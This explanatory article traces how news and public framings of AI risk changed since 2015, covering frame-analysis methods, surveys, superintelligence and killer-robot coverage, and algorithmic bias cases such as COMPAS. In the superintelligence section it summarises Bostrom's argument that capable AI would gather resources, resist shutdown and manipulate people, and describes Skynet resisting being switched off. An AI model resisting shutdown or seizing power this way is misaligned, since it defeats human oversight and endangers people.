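# Public Understanding of AI Risk: How Popular Framings Have Shifted Since 2015

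## What a framing of AI danger is and how it is measured

Public understanding of AI risk is what people outside the field believe about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI): which harms they expect, whom they blame and what they want done. Around 2015, popular discussion centred on machines out of control and killer robots (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision). Since then, it has also covered algorithmic bias, attention-maximising social media, chatbots, job loss, electricity use and misbehaving AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Whether these topics have joined the earlier ones or displaced them depends a good deal on how researchers count, and they use several methods. Most researchers start from the idea of a frame.

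### Frames and agendas

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the definition of a frame that many later researchers borrow. To frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning easier for an audience to notice, understand or remember. A full frame has four parts: a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is the cold-war frame in American foreign news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, their atheistic aggression was condemned, and American support for the other side was the remedy. A text may contain only some of the four parts.

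Suppose a police drone follows the wrong man home. One newspaper reports that the drone's software misreads darker faces, which puts the fault with the firm that trained it and makes an audit the remedy. A second describes the drone as a flying camera that follows people home, so the blame falls on the police and readers may want a ban. A third leads with the drone flying on for a minute after its operator had ordered it back. All three reports can be accurate, but each emphasizes a different part of the story and so suggests a different culprit and remedy.

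Agenda-setting concerns how much attention a subject gets. The theory is that audiences come to think an issue is important when the media give it space and prominence. McCombs and Shaw tested this during the 1968 US presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, and compared the answers with the news available to those voters. The correlation between an issue's prominence in the news and its prominence among the voters was 0.967, though a high correlation is easier to get with only a handful of issues to compare. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlation does not prove the effect, because they compared voters as a group with the news as a whole and did not match individuals to what they read.

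*Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) distinguishes agenda-setting, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it. It also suggests that mere exposure may be enough for agenda-setting, while a frame probably works only on someone who pays attention to the story. A person who scrolls past fifty AI headlines could conclude that AI matters without forming any view of what the danger is.

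Scholars disagree about how broadly to define "frame". Some would limit the term to different wordings of logically identical information. Scheufele and Tewksbury object that a researcher who contrasts, say, financial risks with social consequences is comparing different content, and that nearly all persuasion would then count as framing. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar argue that such a broad concept explains almost nothing. This objection matters for AI because a story about armed drones and a story about biased hiring software concern different technologies, so one could say that the press has simply changed the subject. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) defends the broader definition because the narrow one leaves out much of what journalists do when they frame an issue. The broader definition seems reasonable if the subject is "the danger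 of AI", since the choice of danger also suggests who is to blame and what the remedy is. Even so, an increase in articles about hiring software may only reflect an increase in the amount of such software.

Seven danger frames recur often enough to need names. Their boundaries are loose, and the remedies are the ones advocates commonly propose. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) uses similar descriptions for loss of control, military use and job loss. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) does so for bias, surveillance and misinformation.

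| Frame | Supposed cause | Victim | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A capable AI system that people can no longer correct or stop | Humanity, in the extreme case | Safety research; limits on the most capable systems |
| Killer robots | Armed forces that leave the choice of target to a machine | Civilians and soldiers | A treaty ban; a human decision before each attack |
| Job loss | Employers who replace staff with software or robots | Workers | Retraining; income support |
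| Algorithmic bias | Skewed data and careless design | Groups whom the system treats or misjudges differently | Audits; better data; anti-discrimination law |
| Surveillance | Governments and firms that use AI to track people | Anyone under observation | Privacy law; bans on some uses of facial recognition |
| Engagement optimisation | Companies that rank or generate content to maximise clicks, viewing time or return visits | Users, especially children | Redesigned feeds; age limits |
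| Misinformation and fraud | People who use AI to fake news, voices or images | Voters; targets of scams | Labels; removal by platforms; prosecution |

### How researchers count frames

Content analysis is the systematic counting or coding of what texts contain, and its results depend partly on the search used to collect the texts. Nguyen and Hekman searched four outlets for "AI", "A.I." and "artificial intelligence", and kept an article if a term appeared twice in the body or once in the title or summary. This search misses a report on a "recommendation algorithm" that never uses those terms, so it probably undercounts coverage of engagement optimisation more than coverage of loss of control. Searches also commonly include articles that are not about the topic. In American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic, Kunjar and colleagues found that about a third of the articles containing the disease's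 name were not substantially about it.

The easiest way to find frames in a large set of articles is to use a keyword dictionary. Researchers list words that signal each frame, and a program flags every article that contains one. Nguyen and Hekman read 180 articles before they wrote their list; the signals for bias included "discrimination", "racism" and "sexism", and those for surveillance included "privacy". Anybody can inspect such a list and repeat the count. But because the program only matches words, it counts "we found no sign of discrimination" as bias. It also misses a story about a camera that follows people home if the story doesn't contain "privacy" or another word on the list. Lists also become outdated. A list from 2016 doesn't include "deepfake", and adding the word later makes the danger seem to appear suddenly.

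Topic clustering needs no list. A program turns each article into a row of word weights, which are high for words that are frequent in that article and rare elsewhere. In the textbook formula, the weight is the word's frequency in the article times log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of articles and *n* is the number that contain the word, so a word that appears in every article has a weight of zero. The program then groups articles with similar rows, and people name the groups. Nguyen and Hekman chose 14 groups and based each name on the group's ten most typical words.

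Computational methods often produce topics rather than frames, which was the main criticism in *A Survey of Computational Framing Analysis Approaches* (Ali and Hassan, 2022), a review of 37 studies. The three drone stories share "drone", "police" and "camera", so a clustering program would very likely put them together even though they disagree about who is at fault. Nguyen and Hekman's method also assigns each article to a single group, so if a story blames both the software and the police, one of the two goes unrecorded. To check the results, two people coded 210 articles by hand, and they agreed with the program's grouping in 90% of cases. This is decent evidence that the sorting works, but it doesn't show whether a label like "A.I. & Healthcare", which names no culprit and no remedy, is a frame at all.

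Human coders can read for blame and remedy. A team writes a codebook that defines each frame with examples, two or more people code the same articles separately, and the team works out how far they agree beyond what luck would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare frames. If two coders each tick "killer robots" at random for 10% of articles, they will agree on 82% of the articles by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

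In the mpox study, two coders looked for seven frames in 100 articles and reached a kappa of 0.57, which rose to 0.84 after they discussed their disagreements. Kunjar and colleagues credit the discussion, probably rightly, but the coders may also just have trained each other to see the same thing. The researchers mention a related worry about "coder frames", which come from a researcher's first impressions and not from the text. They also gave the task to several large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.63, about level with the humans before their discussion. One author's final labels served as the answer key, so any difference from that person's reading lowered a model's score. Newer models may well do better.

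Coding by hand is slow, so some researchers hire crowd workers. Fast and Horvitz took more than 8,000 paragraphs from thirty years of the *New York Times*, each containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers per paragraph to tick the hopes and fears it expressed. The workers did not always agree, so the results depend on how many ticks are required. For military uses of AI, Fast and Horvitz checked the ticked paragraphs themselves. When one tick sufficed, 81% of the paragraphs expressed the concern. When they required two ticks, every paragraph did, but the rule missed 41% of the genuine cases. Requiring three ticks missed 82%. The same newspaper text that produces 100 flagged paragraphs with one tick would therefore produce about 48 with two and 15 with three.

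The researchers counted a concern as present if even one of the three workers ticked it, because many of the concerns were rare. This rule is defensible for measuring a trend if workers make the same mistakes every year, but it makes the level in any single year hard to trust. The researchers tested the rule on only one concern. They did not check paragraphs that no worker had ticked, so the number of missed cases is unknown.

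That study counted an article as expressing a fear if at least one paragraph did, so a passing joke about robot soldiers counted as much as a front-page investigation. Entman had complained in 1993 that coders add up messages and neglect how prominent each one is in the text.

### Count and share

Once the articles are labeled, researchers can report how many use a frame (the count) or what percentage of all articles about AI use it (the share).

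A hypothetical newspaper prints 200 articles about AI in its first year, and 40 of them use the killer-robot frame, so the frame has a count of 40 and a share of 20%. Some years later, the paper prints 2,000 articles about AI in a year, and 80 of them use the frame. The count has doubled, but the share has fallen to 4% because total AI coverage grew tenfold.

Killer robots have become less prominent as a share of AI news, even though the number of articles about them has grown. The count is the better guide to how often a regular reader sees the idea, and the share is the better guide to what AI news is mostly about. Neither measure shows that editors lost interest in killer robots, since the 1,800 extra articles might be largely about product launches and company earnings. A third measure is the frame's share of everything the newspaper prints. If the newspaper's total output stays at 50,000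 articles a year, that share has risen from 0.08% to 0.16%.

The way articles are labeled can make one frame appear to displace another. If each article gets exactly one label, the frames' shares must add up to 100%, so a new frame's share can rise only if the older ones fall, whereas if an article can have several labels, the shares of all the danger frames can rise at once.

### Why news is weak evidence of belief

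Fast and Horvitz treat the *New York Times* as a proxy for public opinion because, they say, no other collection of texts reaches so far back. The choice is understandable, but the newspaper is a poor proxy because its readers are only part of the public and may not believe what they read. Entman distinguishes four places where frames exist: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the wider culture. He says explicitly that finding a frame in the text does not guarantee that it influences what the audience thinks, because people notice what fits the ideas they already hold and can overlook what a text stresses.

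Scheufele and Tewksbury describe survey research on the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which people combined parts of the media's "war" and "crime" frames rather than simply adopting one. They also cite a study in which the public's own framing of an issue substantially shaped the news about it. And a single event, such as a fatal crash of a driverless car, can change the views of journalists and the public on the same day without either group having persuaded the other. Media content is therefore good evidence of what people had the chance to hear, but finding out what they believe requires asking them.

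### What a survey question does to the answer

The best-documented problem with asking people is that their answers depend on the wording. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of subjects preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when the same programme was described as one under which 400 would die. Entman also cites a finding that a majority supported the rights of AIDS patients when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. He concludes that most people answer using the considerations that the question itself supplies.

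The wording of a poll question could change people's answers about AI. "Should the government slow down AI systems that their makers may be unable to control?" encourages a yes, while "Should the government slow down AI research while rival countries press ahead?" encourages a no. The same person could give both answers on the same afternoon, so publishing only one of the results could produce a misleading headline.

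Prompting matters at least as much. A prompted question names the risk, as in "How worried are you that AI could cause human extinction?" An unprompted question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", leaves the respondent to name one. Imagine that 55% of a sample say they are at least somewhat worried when the pollster names extinction, and 3% bring it up themselves. These figures don't conflict, because the first measures how many people accept the worry once someone raises it. The second is closer to what pollsters mean by salience, which is how readily people think of an issue and how high they rank it against others. McCombs and Shaw used an unprompted question for this reason. The two figures would give opposite impressions of whether the danger is neglected, meaning that it gets too little attention or money for its size.

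Unprompted questions also measure people's views imperfectly. They favour whatever was in the news that week, and they undercount people who worry about something but lack a word for it. Someone has to sort the answers into categories, so the problems of coding apply here too.

Survey results also depend on who answers. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way for a figure near 50%, and a subgroup of 100 has a margin of about 10. These margins cover only the chance variation in random sampling. If 50% of graduates and 30% of everybody else worry about AI, and graduates are 35% of the population, the true figure is 37%. An online panel in which 60% of the members are graduates will show 42%, however large it is. Pollsters can give the graduates less weight, but this assumes that graduates who join panels think like graduates who don't. That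 may not hold for AI, since people who spend their evenings online may have different views from people who avoid computers. If nobody changes their mind over the next year, but a second pollster with a better sample then asks the same question and gets 37%, newspapers may report that worry about AI is falling.

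## 2014 to 2016: killer robots and machines out of control

Between 2014 and 2016, two worries about AI reached the public together. One was that a machine far more capable than people might pursue its goals at their expense, with nobody able to stop it. The other was that armies would let software decide whom to kill. The people who raised these worries had different reasons and wanted different remedies, but editors often illustrated both with the metal skeleton from the *Terminator* films. The two worries are also hard to separate in the data.

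### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the worry about machines out of control at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field. He argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal, including one that its designers specified carelessly. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the system is switched off, so very different systems would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. One that planned well enough might succeed against human opposition. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine that is given the job of making paperclips and turns the planet into them. Such a machine would not need to hate anyone, and it would not need a gun or a body if it could persuade, pay or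 trick people into doing the physical work.

Critics attacked every step of this argument, and many AI researchers thought such machines were too far off to worry about. But most of the public heard only the conclusion, usually from somebody famous. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and said that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing it to summoning a demon. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

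Musk and Hawking then signed an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published in January 2015. The letter was much milder than the interviews. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis on AI in the American news, quotes its main claim, that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" is important and timely. The signers asked for research but not for a pause, which one of the 2023 open letters requested. Obozintsev complains that journalists misrepresented Musk and Hawking, and she cites a 2017 interview in which Musk denied that he wanted AI development to stop. Her complaint is fair about coverage of the letter but less convincing about Musk in general, since he chose the image of a demon himself.

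### Autonomous weapons

The second worry already had an organised movement behind it. A coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in 2013 to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) describes several arguments that opponents of these weapons use, including that a machine can't interpret a situation well enough to obey the laws of war, that nobody would be clearly responsible for an unlawful killing, and that death by machine offends human dignity. Better software might eventually answer the first argument, but it would do little to answer the other two.

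In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a second letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed it, as did Hawking and Musk. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and warned that such weapons would be cheap and easy to copy, like the Kalashnikov rifle. The researchers were also protecting their field. A *New York Times* paragraph that Fast and Horvitz reprint as an example describes the same concern, that if people associate AI with weapons, a backlash could hold back useful kinds of AI.

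The campaign's most successful piece of publicity was "Slaughterbots", a short film that the Future of Life Institute made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and released in November 2017. It shows palm-sized drones that recognise a face, fly to it and set off an explosive charge. The film is frightening because the drones work perfectly, killing the people their owners want dead. In Bostrom's story, by contrast, the machine follows its instructions to a result that nobody wanted, and the people in charge can't stop it.

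The two problems need different remedies. A treaty that requires a human decision before each attack would not stop a system that takes power through money and persuasion. Research that makes machines follow their users' intentions more reliably would help with Bostrom's problem, but it would also make drones more useful to a dictator.

### How the Terminator joined them

The *Terminator* films contain both dangers. In Obozintsev's summary, Skynet is a defence system that a contractor builds for the American military to eliminate human error and slow reaction times. It becomes self-aware, its makers try to switch it off, and it sets out to exterminate humanity, partly with androids. Journalists could illustrate stories about either weapons or superintelligence with images from the same film.

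People also used the same words to talk about weapons and about machines out of control. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he didn't worry about killer robots for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He meant machines that turn evil in the distant future, not the armed drones that diplomats were discussing in Geneva. Imbrie and colleagues illustrate the killer-robots frame with a CNN report on General Paul Selva, who was discussing weapons when he warned against unleashing robots "that we don't know how to control".

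People who worried about superintelligence disliked the pictures because they gave the danger a body and malice. A reader who found the skeleton silly could dismiss the whole argument, though the argument doesn't require a body or malice. For opponents of autonomous weapons, the problem was that the skeleton made their subject look like science fiction, when the weapons they had in mind might be small, ugly and on sale within a few years. Journalists still have to correct this impression. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a weapon is autonomous because of what it does, whatever it looks like, and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

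Both groups were partly responsible for the confusion. Campaigners chose the name "killer robots" themselves, and it got them more attention than "lethal autonomous weapons systems" would have. The Future of Life Institute organized both letters, many of the same people signed them, and the research agenda attached to the January letter discussed both autonomous weapons and the long-term control of AI. It was understandable for newspaper readers in 2015 to think that Hawking and Musk were worried about a single problem of dangerous robots.

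Newspapers may have confused killer robots with machines out of control less than the complaints suggest. Obozintsev coded 64 articles and CNN segments from 2007 to 2017, and only nine mentioned a fictional AI. *Terminator* references mostly appeared in stories about autonomous weapons, while HAL, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, appeared in stories about machines that talk or think like people. This evidence is largely anecdotal, since there were only four mentions of the *Terminator* films and three of HAL, and it covers the text of the stories but not their pictures.

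### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz can separate the two worries, at least in principle, because their crowd workers had separate boxes to tick for loss of control and military uses. The workers' more than 8,000 paragraphs came from over 3 million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016. Coverage of AI fell after 1987 to a low point in 1995, and then rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the rise is unclear, but they mention progress in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of scientists at Asilomar, California, on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so he helped create some of the coverage that the study counted.

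In most of the thirty years, the newspaper published two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones, based on workers' ratings of each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. Workers agreed on the direction only about 70% of the time, but random errors would tend to narrow the gap between optimistic and pessimistic articles, so the true ratio is probably at least that high.

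Fear of losing control of AI grew within this cheerful coverage. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that mentioned it was more than three times its level in the 1980s. Total AI coverage was also growing quickly, so the number of such articles must have risen even faster. Concern about machines without ethics also increased, partly because of the same existential worries, and so did concern about jobs.

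The overall balance could stay steady because an older kind of pessimism had faded. Critics in the 1980s thought the field had promised too much, and Fast and Horvitz found that worry about lack of progress peaked in 1988, when the typical complaint was that AI didn't work. In 2015, many critics feared instead that the field would achieve what it had promised.

The tripling is less certain than it sounds. Across the thirty years, Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control, fewer than eight a year in a newspaper that printed roughly 100,000 articles a year. The comparison with the 1980s depends on a few dozen articles at most, and in a year with few mentions, two or three articles could visibly change the percentage. Because one worker's tick was enough to flag a paragraph, some were flagged wrongly, including about a fifth of those on military uses. If the rate was similar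 for loss of control, about 45 of the 231 mentions were wrong.

Film references may also have blurred the categories. The description of loss of control gave Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples, and the description of military uses gave robotic soldiers and killer drones. A paragraph that compared a new drone to the Terminator could plausibly fit either category, or both.

Even so, the direction of the trend is probably right. Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that contained "artificial intelligence". The share of posts about loss of control rose similarly, and in a sample of 100 posts the program was right about 80% of the time. This is some evidence that the trend wasn't limited to the newspaper, but it isn't independent evidence about the public, because Reddit's users don't represent the public and many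 of them were presumably discussing the same news stories.

Fast and Horvitz's summary of the concerns that grew lists loss of control, ethics and jobs, but not military uses. The new element in *New York Times* coverage from 2014 to 2016 therefore seems to have been machines out of control more than weapons. The link between robots and weapons was much older, since robots appear in the newspaper's abstracts from the 1950s mainly in connection with missiles, one of which was described as "the almost human robot of the skies".

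### The rise and fall of the killer-robots share

Imbrie and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, looked at many more outlets and a later period. They searched 7.9 million English-language articles published by American sources between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. They then used keyword lists to find four frames: AI as a race between countries or companies ("Competition"), machines replacing workers ("World Without Work"), AI as a source of enormous wealth ("Economic Gold Rush"), and "Killer Robots".

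| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year in which the share peaked | Uses in the *New York Times*, 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 | 105 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 | 79 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 | 7 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 | 121 |

In 2015 the Killer Robots framing was almost as common as Competition. By 2020 it was the least common of the four framings, and Imbrie and colleagues suggest that concern about military AI may have become less prominent.

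The Killer Robots frame became a smaller share of AI news, but a regular reader would not have seen it disappear. A fifth of its 480 uses came in 2020, about twice the average of 48 a year over the eight earlier years, though 2015 may have matched it. Other AI news grew faster. If 728 uses of the Competition frame made up 1.3% of AI articles in 2020, there were about 56,000 AI articles that year, or 45% of the nine-year collection. Competition kept pace with this growth, with 43% of its uses in 2020, compared with 20% for Killer Robots.

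The kind of publication in the database matters at least as much. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied about 43% of the AI articles but only 36 of the 480 uses of the killer-robots frame. The *New York Times* supplied about 3% of the AI articles and a quarter of the uses. That works out to roughly 3% of its AI articles using the frame, compared with less than 0.1% at PR Newswire. Killer robots was the most common of the four frames in the *Times* over the whole period, ahead of Competition. *Slate* and the *Christian Science Monitor* also used it more than any of the others.

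So newspaper readers could have had a very different impression of AI from the one the overall shares suggest. If press releases became a larger part of the database after 2015, the killer-robots share would have fallen even if newspaper coverage had not changed. Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for changes in which outlets the database held. They say that excluding the outlets that appear only in 2020 would not alter their conclusions. That addresses part of the problem, but not the effect of outlets that published more.

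Their search also doesn't separate the two worries. The list for Killer Robots included "autonomous weapons", "slaughterbots" and "laws of war", but also "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". An article about Bostrom's book that never mentioned a weapon could count as a killer-robots article. The flagged articles mentioned Musk more often than anyone else, and he had warned about both. The peak in 2015 could therefore reflect the superintelligence debate, the weapons campaign or some mixture, and the later decline could hide opposite trends in the two. Other terms were even less specific. "Autonomy" might come from a story about self-driving cars, and "ban" close to "AI" could concern facial recognition.

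Imbrie and colleagues point out that the 2015 peak coincided with heavy outreach by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which very likely contributed. But the shares of Competition and World Without Work peaked in the same year, and the campaign had no obvious reason to promote either. There was probably a more general change, perhaps that AI news in 2015 contained more argument about the future and less routine corporate news. They also suggest that "Slaughterbots" might explain a smaller rise in 2017. The film came out in mid-November, so it had about six weeks to affect that year's figures. Selva's testimony in July and a letter from the founders of robotics and AI companies in August had more time to do so.

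More than 95% of the AI articles in the collection used none of the four frames. Some used another frame, such as surveillance or bias. Many were effectively advertisements, or mentioned AI in passing as a product feature. The researchers read 250 articles to check for missed cases and found "only six", but the frames are so rare that even this rate would mean the search missed a large share of them. If six in 250 is typical, it missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. With so small a sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,000 to 6,000. The comparison between frames holds only if the search missed each frame at about the same rate.

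Obozintsev got a much higher figure for alarming coverage. She looked only at stories with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening, and found a "Pandora's box" frame, meaning science that runs out of control, in 21 of 64 (33%). A social progress frame appeared in 43 (67%, misprinted in the thesis as 57%). The Pandora's box figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, and her two coders' agreement on that frame was low enough that it might have been chance. Still, the gap between 33% and the 0.4% of articles that Imbrie and colleagues flagged as Killer Robots is too wide for sampling error to explain. Obozintsev used a broader definition of danger and excluded articles that mentioned AI only in passing, so any percentage for frightening AI news in these years should be quoted with a description of the articles it covers.

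### What audiences took from the robots

In March 2018, Obozintsev also ran an experiment on 176 students in communication courses at an American university. Each student read one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. One version stressed benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another stressed dangers, such as insurers raising fees for customers who show signs of depression. A third included both, and the fourth included neither. The students then answered questions about their feelings and opinions.

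Which version students read made almost no difference. Those who read about both benefits and dangers reported somewhat more hope and enthusiasm, and Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the benefits more credible. That may be true, but the result could also be due to chance. She tested twelve outcomes in three ways each and found one significant result in 36 tests, when about two would be expected by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold. The experiment also provides little direct evidence about robot imagery, because the alarming version was about privacy and no students were shown a picture of a Terminator.

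Obozintsev also asked the students an open question about what they thought of when they heard or read about AI. Most described some threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. They wrote about a "robot apocalypse", robots taking over the world, and Skynet. The article was about software that reads faces, so the robots almost certainly came from somewhere else, probably films, but Obozintsev did not ask where the students had got these ideas. She had also just asked them how worried and afraid they felt, which may have prompted some of them to describe threats.

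The students' first associations with AI differed from their strongest beliefs. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 3.22, barely above neutral, on whether machines may become smart enough to control humans, and 4.27 on whether AI will replace people in many labour-intensive tasks. They were mostly white, mostly female students at one university, so their answers don't represent the public's. Still, the results suggest why nearly everyone can share a vivid image without strongly believing in it. Somebody who answers "the Terminator" when asked about AI might only be naming the best-known robot.

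### The weapons talks in 2026

The campaign for a treaty has continued for more than a decade since its share of the news peaked. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

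The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. WUWM's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines and that Russia held up the agenda on the first day. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists say armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that strike on their own, but there has been no widespread rollout.

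The two worries of 2015 still appear in the same news stories. AP described the outcome in Geneva as the latest failure to set limits on AI as experts warn of systems "breaking out of human control and going rogue". One critic it quoted, Max Tegmark, is a founder of the institute that organised both of the 2015 letters.

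## 2016 to 2019: algorithmic bias

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 were mostly about machines that nobody had built yet. From 2016 to 2019, a growing number of stories covered algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how an automated system treats or misjudges groups of people. These stories concerned ordinary software already used to judge people, such as programs that rated how dangerous a defendant was. The danger came from people relying on software that was often not very good, rather than from the extreme capability of the machine Bostrom imagined.

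### The cases

In an early case, in June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures automatically, had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. In 2018 reporters at *Wired* found that a search for "gorilla" still returned nothing, even when they had uploaded pictures of gorillas, so the company had hidden the error without fixing it. The label was insulting, but nobody went to jail or lost a job because of it, and the story was easy to treat as an embarrassing bug.

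*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article for the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, investigated COMPAS, a program used in court to score defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime. The article opens with two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, 18 and black, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, and the two dropped them when a woman ran after them. Vernon Prater, 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden a high risk and Prater a low one. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

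The scores could affect how long people spent in prison. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly's lawyer had agreed to a plea deal after the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, said they were "about as bad as it could be", and gave him two years in state prison.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, did not disclose how it calculated the scores. The scores are based on 137 questions, none about race. Some ask whether a parent ever went to jail, or how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Tim Brennan, one of the company's founders, told Angwin and colleagues that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out reduces accuracy. A program can therefore treat racial groups differently even without data on anyone's race.

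The mathematician Cathy O'Neil gave the pattern a name in her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, published in September 2016. She used the term for models that are opaque, operate on a large scale and damage people's lives. The book covers models used by school districts, lenders and employers. In one example, a well-regarded teacher in Washington, D.C., lost her job largely because of a score that a formula derived from her pupils' test results. O'Neil had already connected her argument to the Florida investigation in *ProPublica report* (2016), a post on her blog, mathbabe, the day after the article came out. She wrote there that her book featured this class of scoring model.

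The next well-known case involved face-analysis software. *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but their error rates were below 1% for lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women. Classifying a face as male or female is a different task from identifying the person, though people often cite the study as evidence about facial recognition. In 2019 the US standards agency reported that many identification programs also produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces.

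In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had tried to build a program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Engineers had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon found the fault itself and edited the program to ignore such terms, but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. The program is the best-known example of biased hiring software, although Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, so it may never have denied anyone a job.

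These stories were easier to report than those about superintelligence. A journalist could name the company and interview the person the software had misjudged, and the usual remedies, such as audits and better data, were familiar from other kinds of regulation. The frame was complete in Entman's terms. Reporters could also test claims against records, as ProPublica did in Florida, but the COMPAS case shows that records do not always settle whether a system is biased.

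### The COMPAS numbers

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then searched court and jail records for new offences. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 or more as a flag, which combines the program's "medium" and "high" categories. They counted defendants as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations.

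| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Among the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 805, a false-positive rate of 45%. Among the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, it had flagged 349, or 23%. However, it had failed to flag 48% of the white defendants who reoffended, compared with 28% of the black defendants who did. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, the false-positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

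In *Response to ProPublica*, a statement on the website of equivant, the company that now sells COMPAS, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Its defence uses the same table but calculates the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. Of the 2,174 black defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 63% reoffended, compared with 59% of the 854 white defendants it flagged. A flag therefore indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, and if anything it slightly understated the risk for black defendants.

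Both sides accepted these figures but disagreed about which comparison shows whether a score is fair. ProPublica had published the 63% and 59% itself. A judge sees the score and doesn't know who will reoffend, so the judge needs a flag to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending for every defendant who gets one. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being flagged anyway, which was nearly twice as high for black defendants.

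### Why the score could not pass both tests

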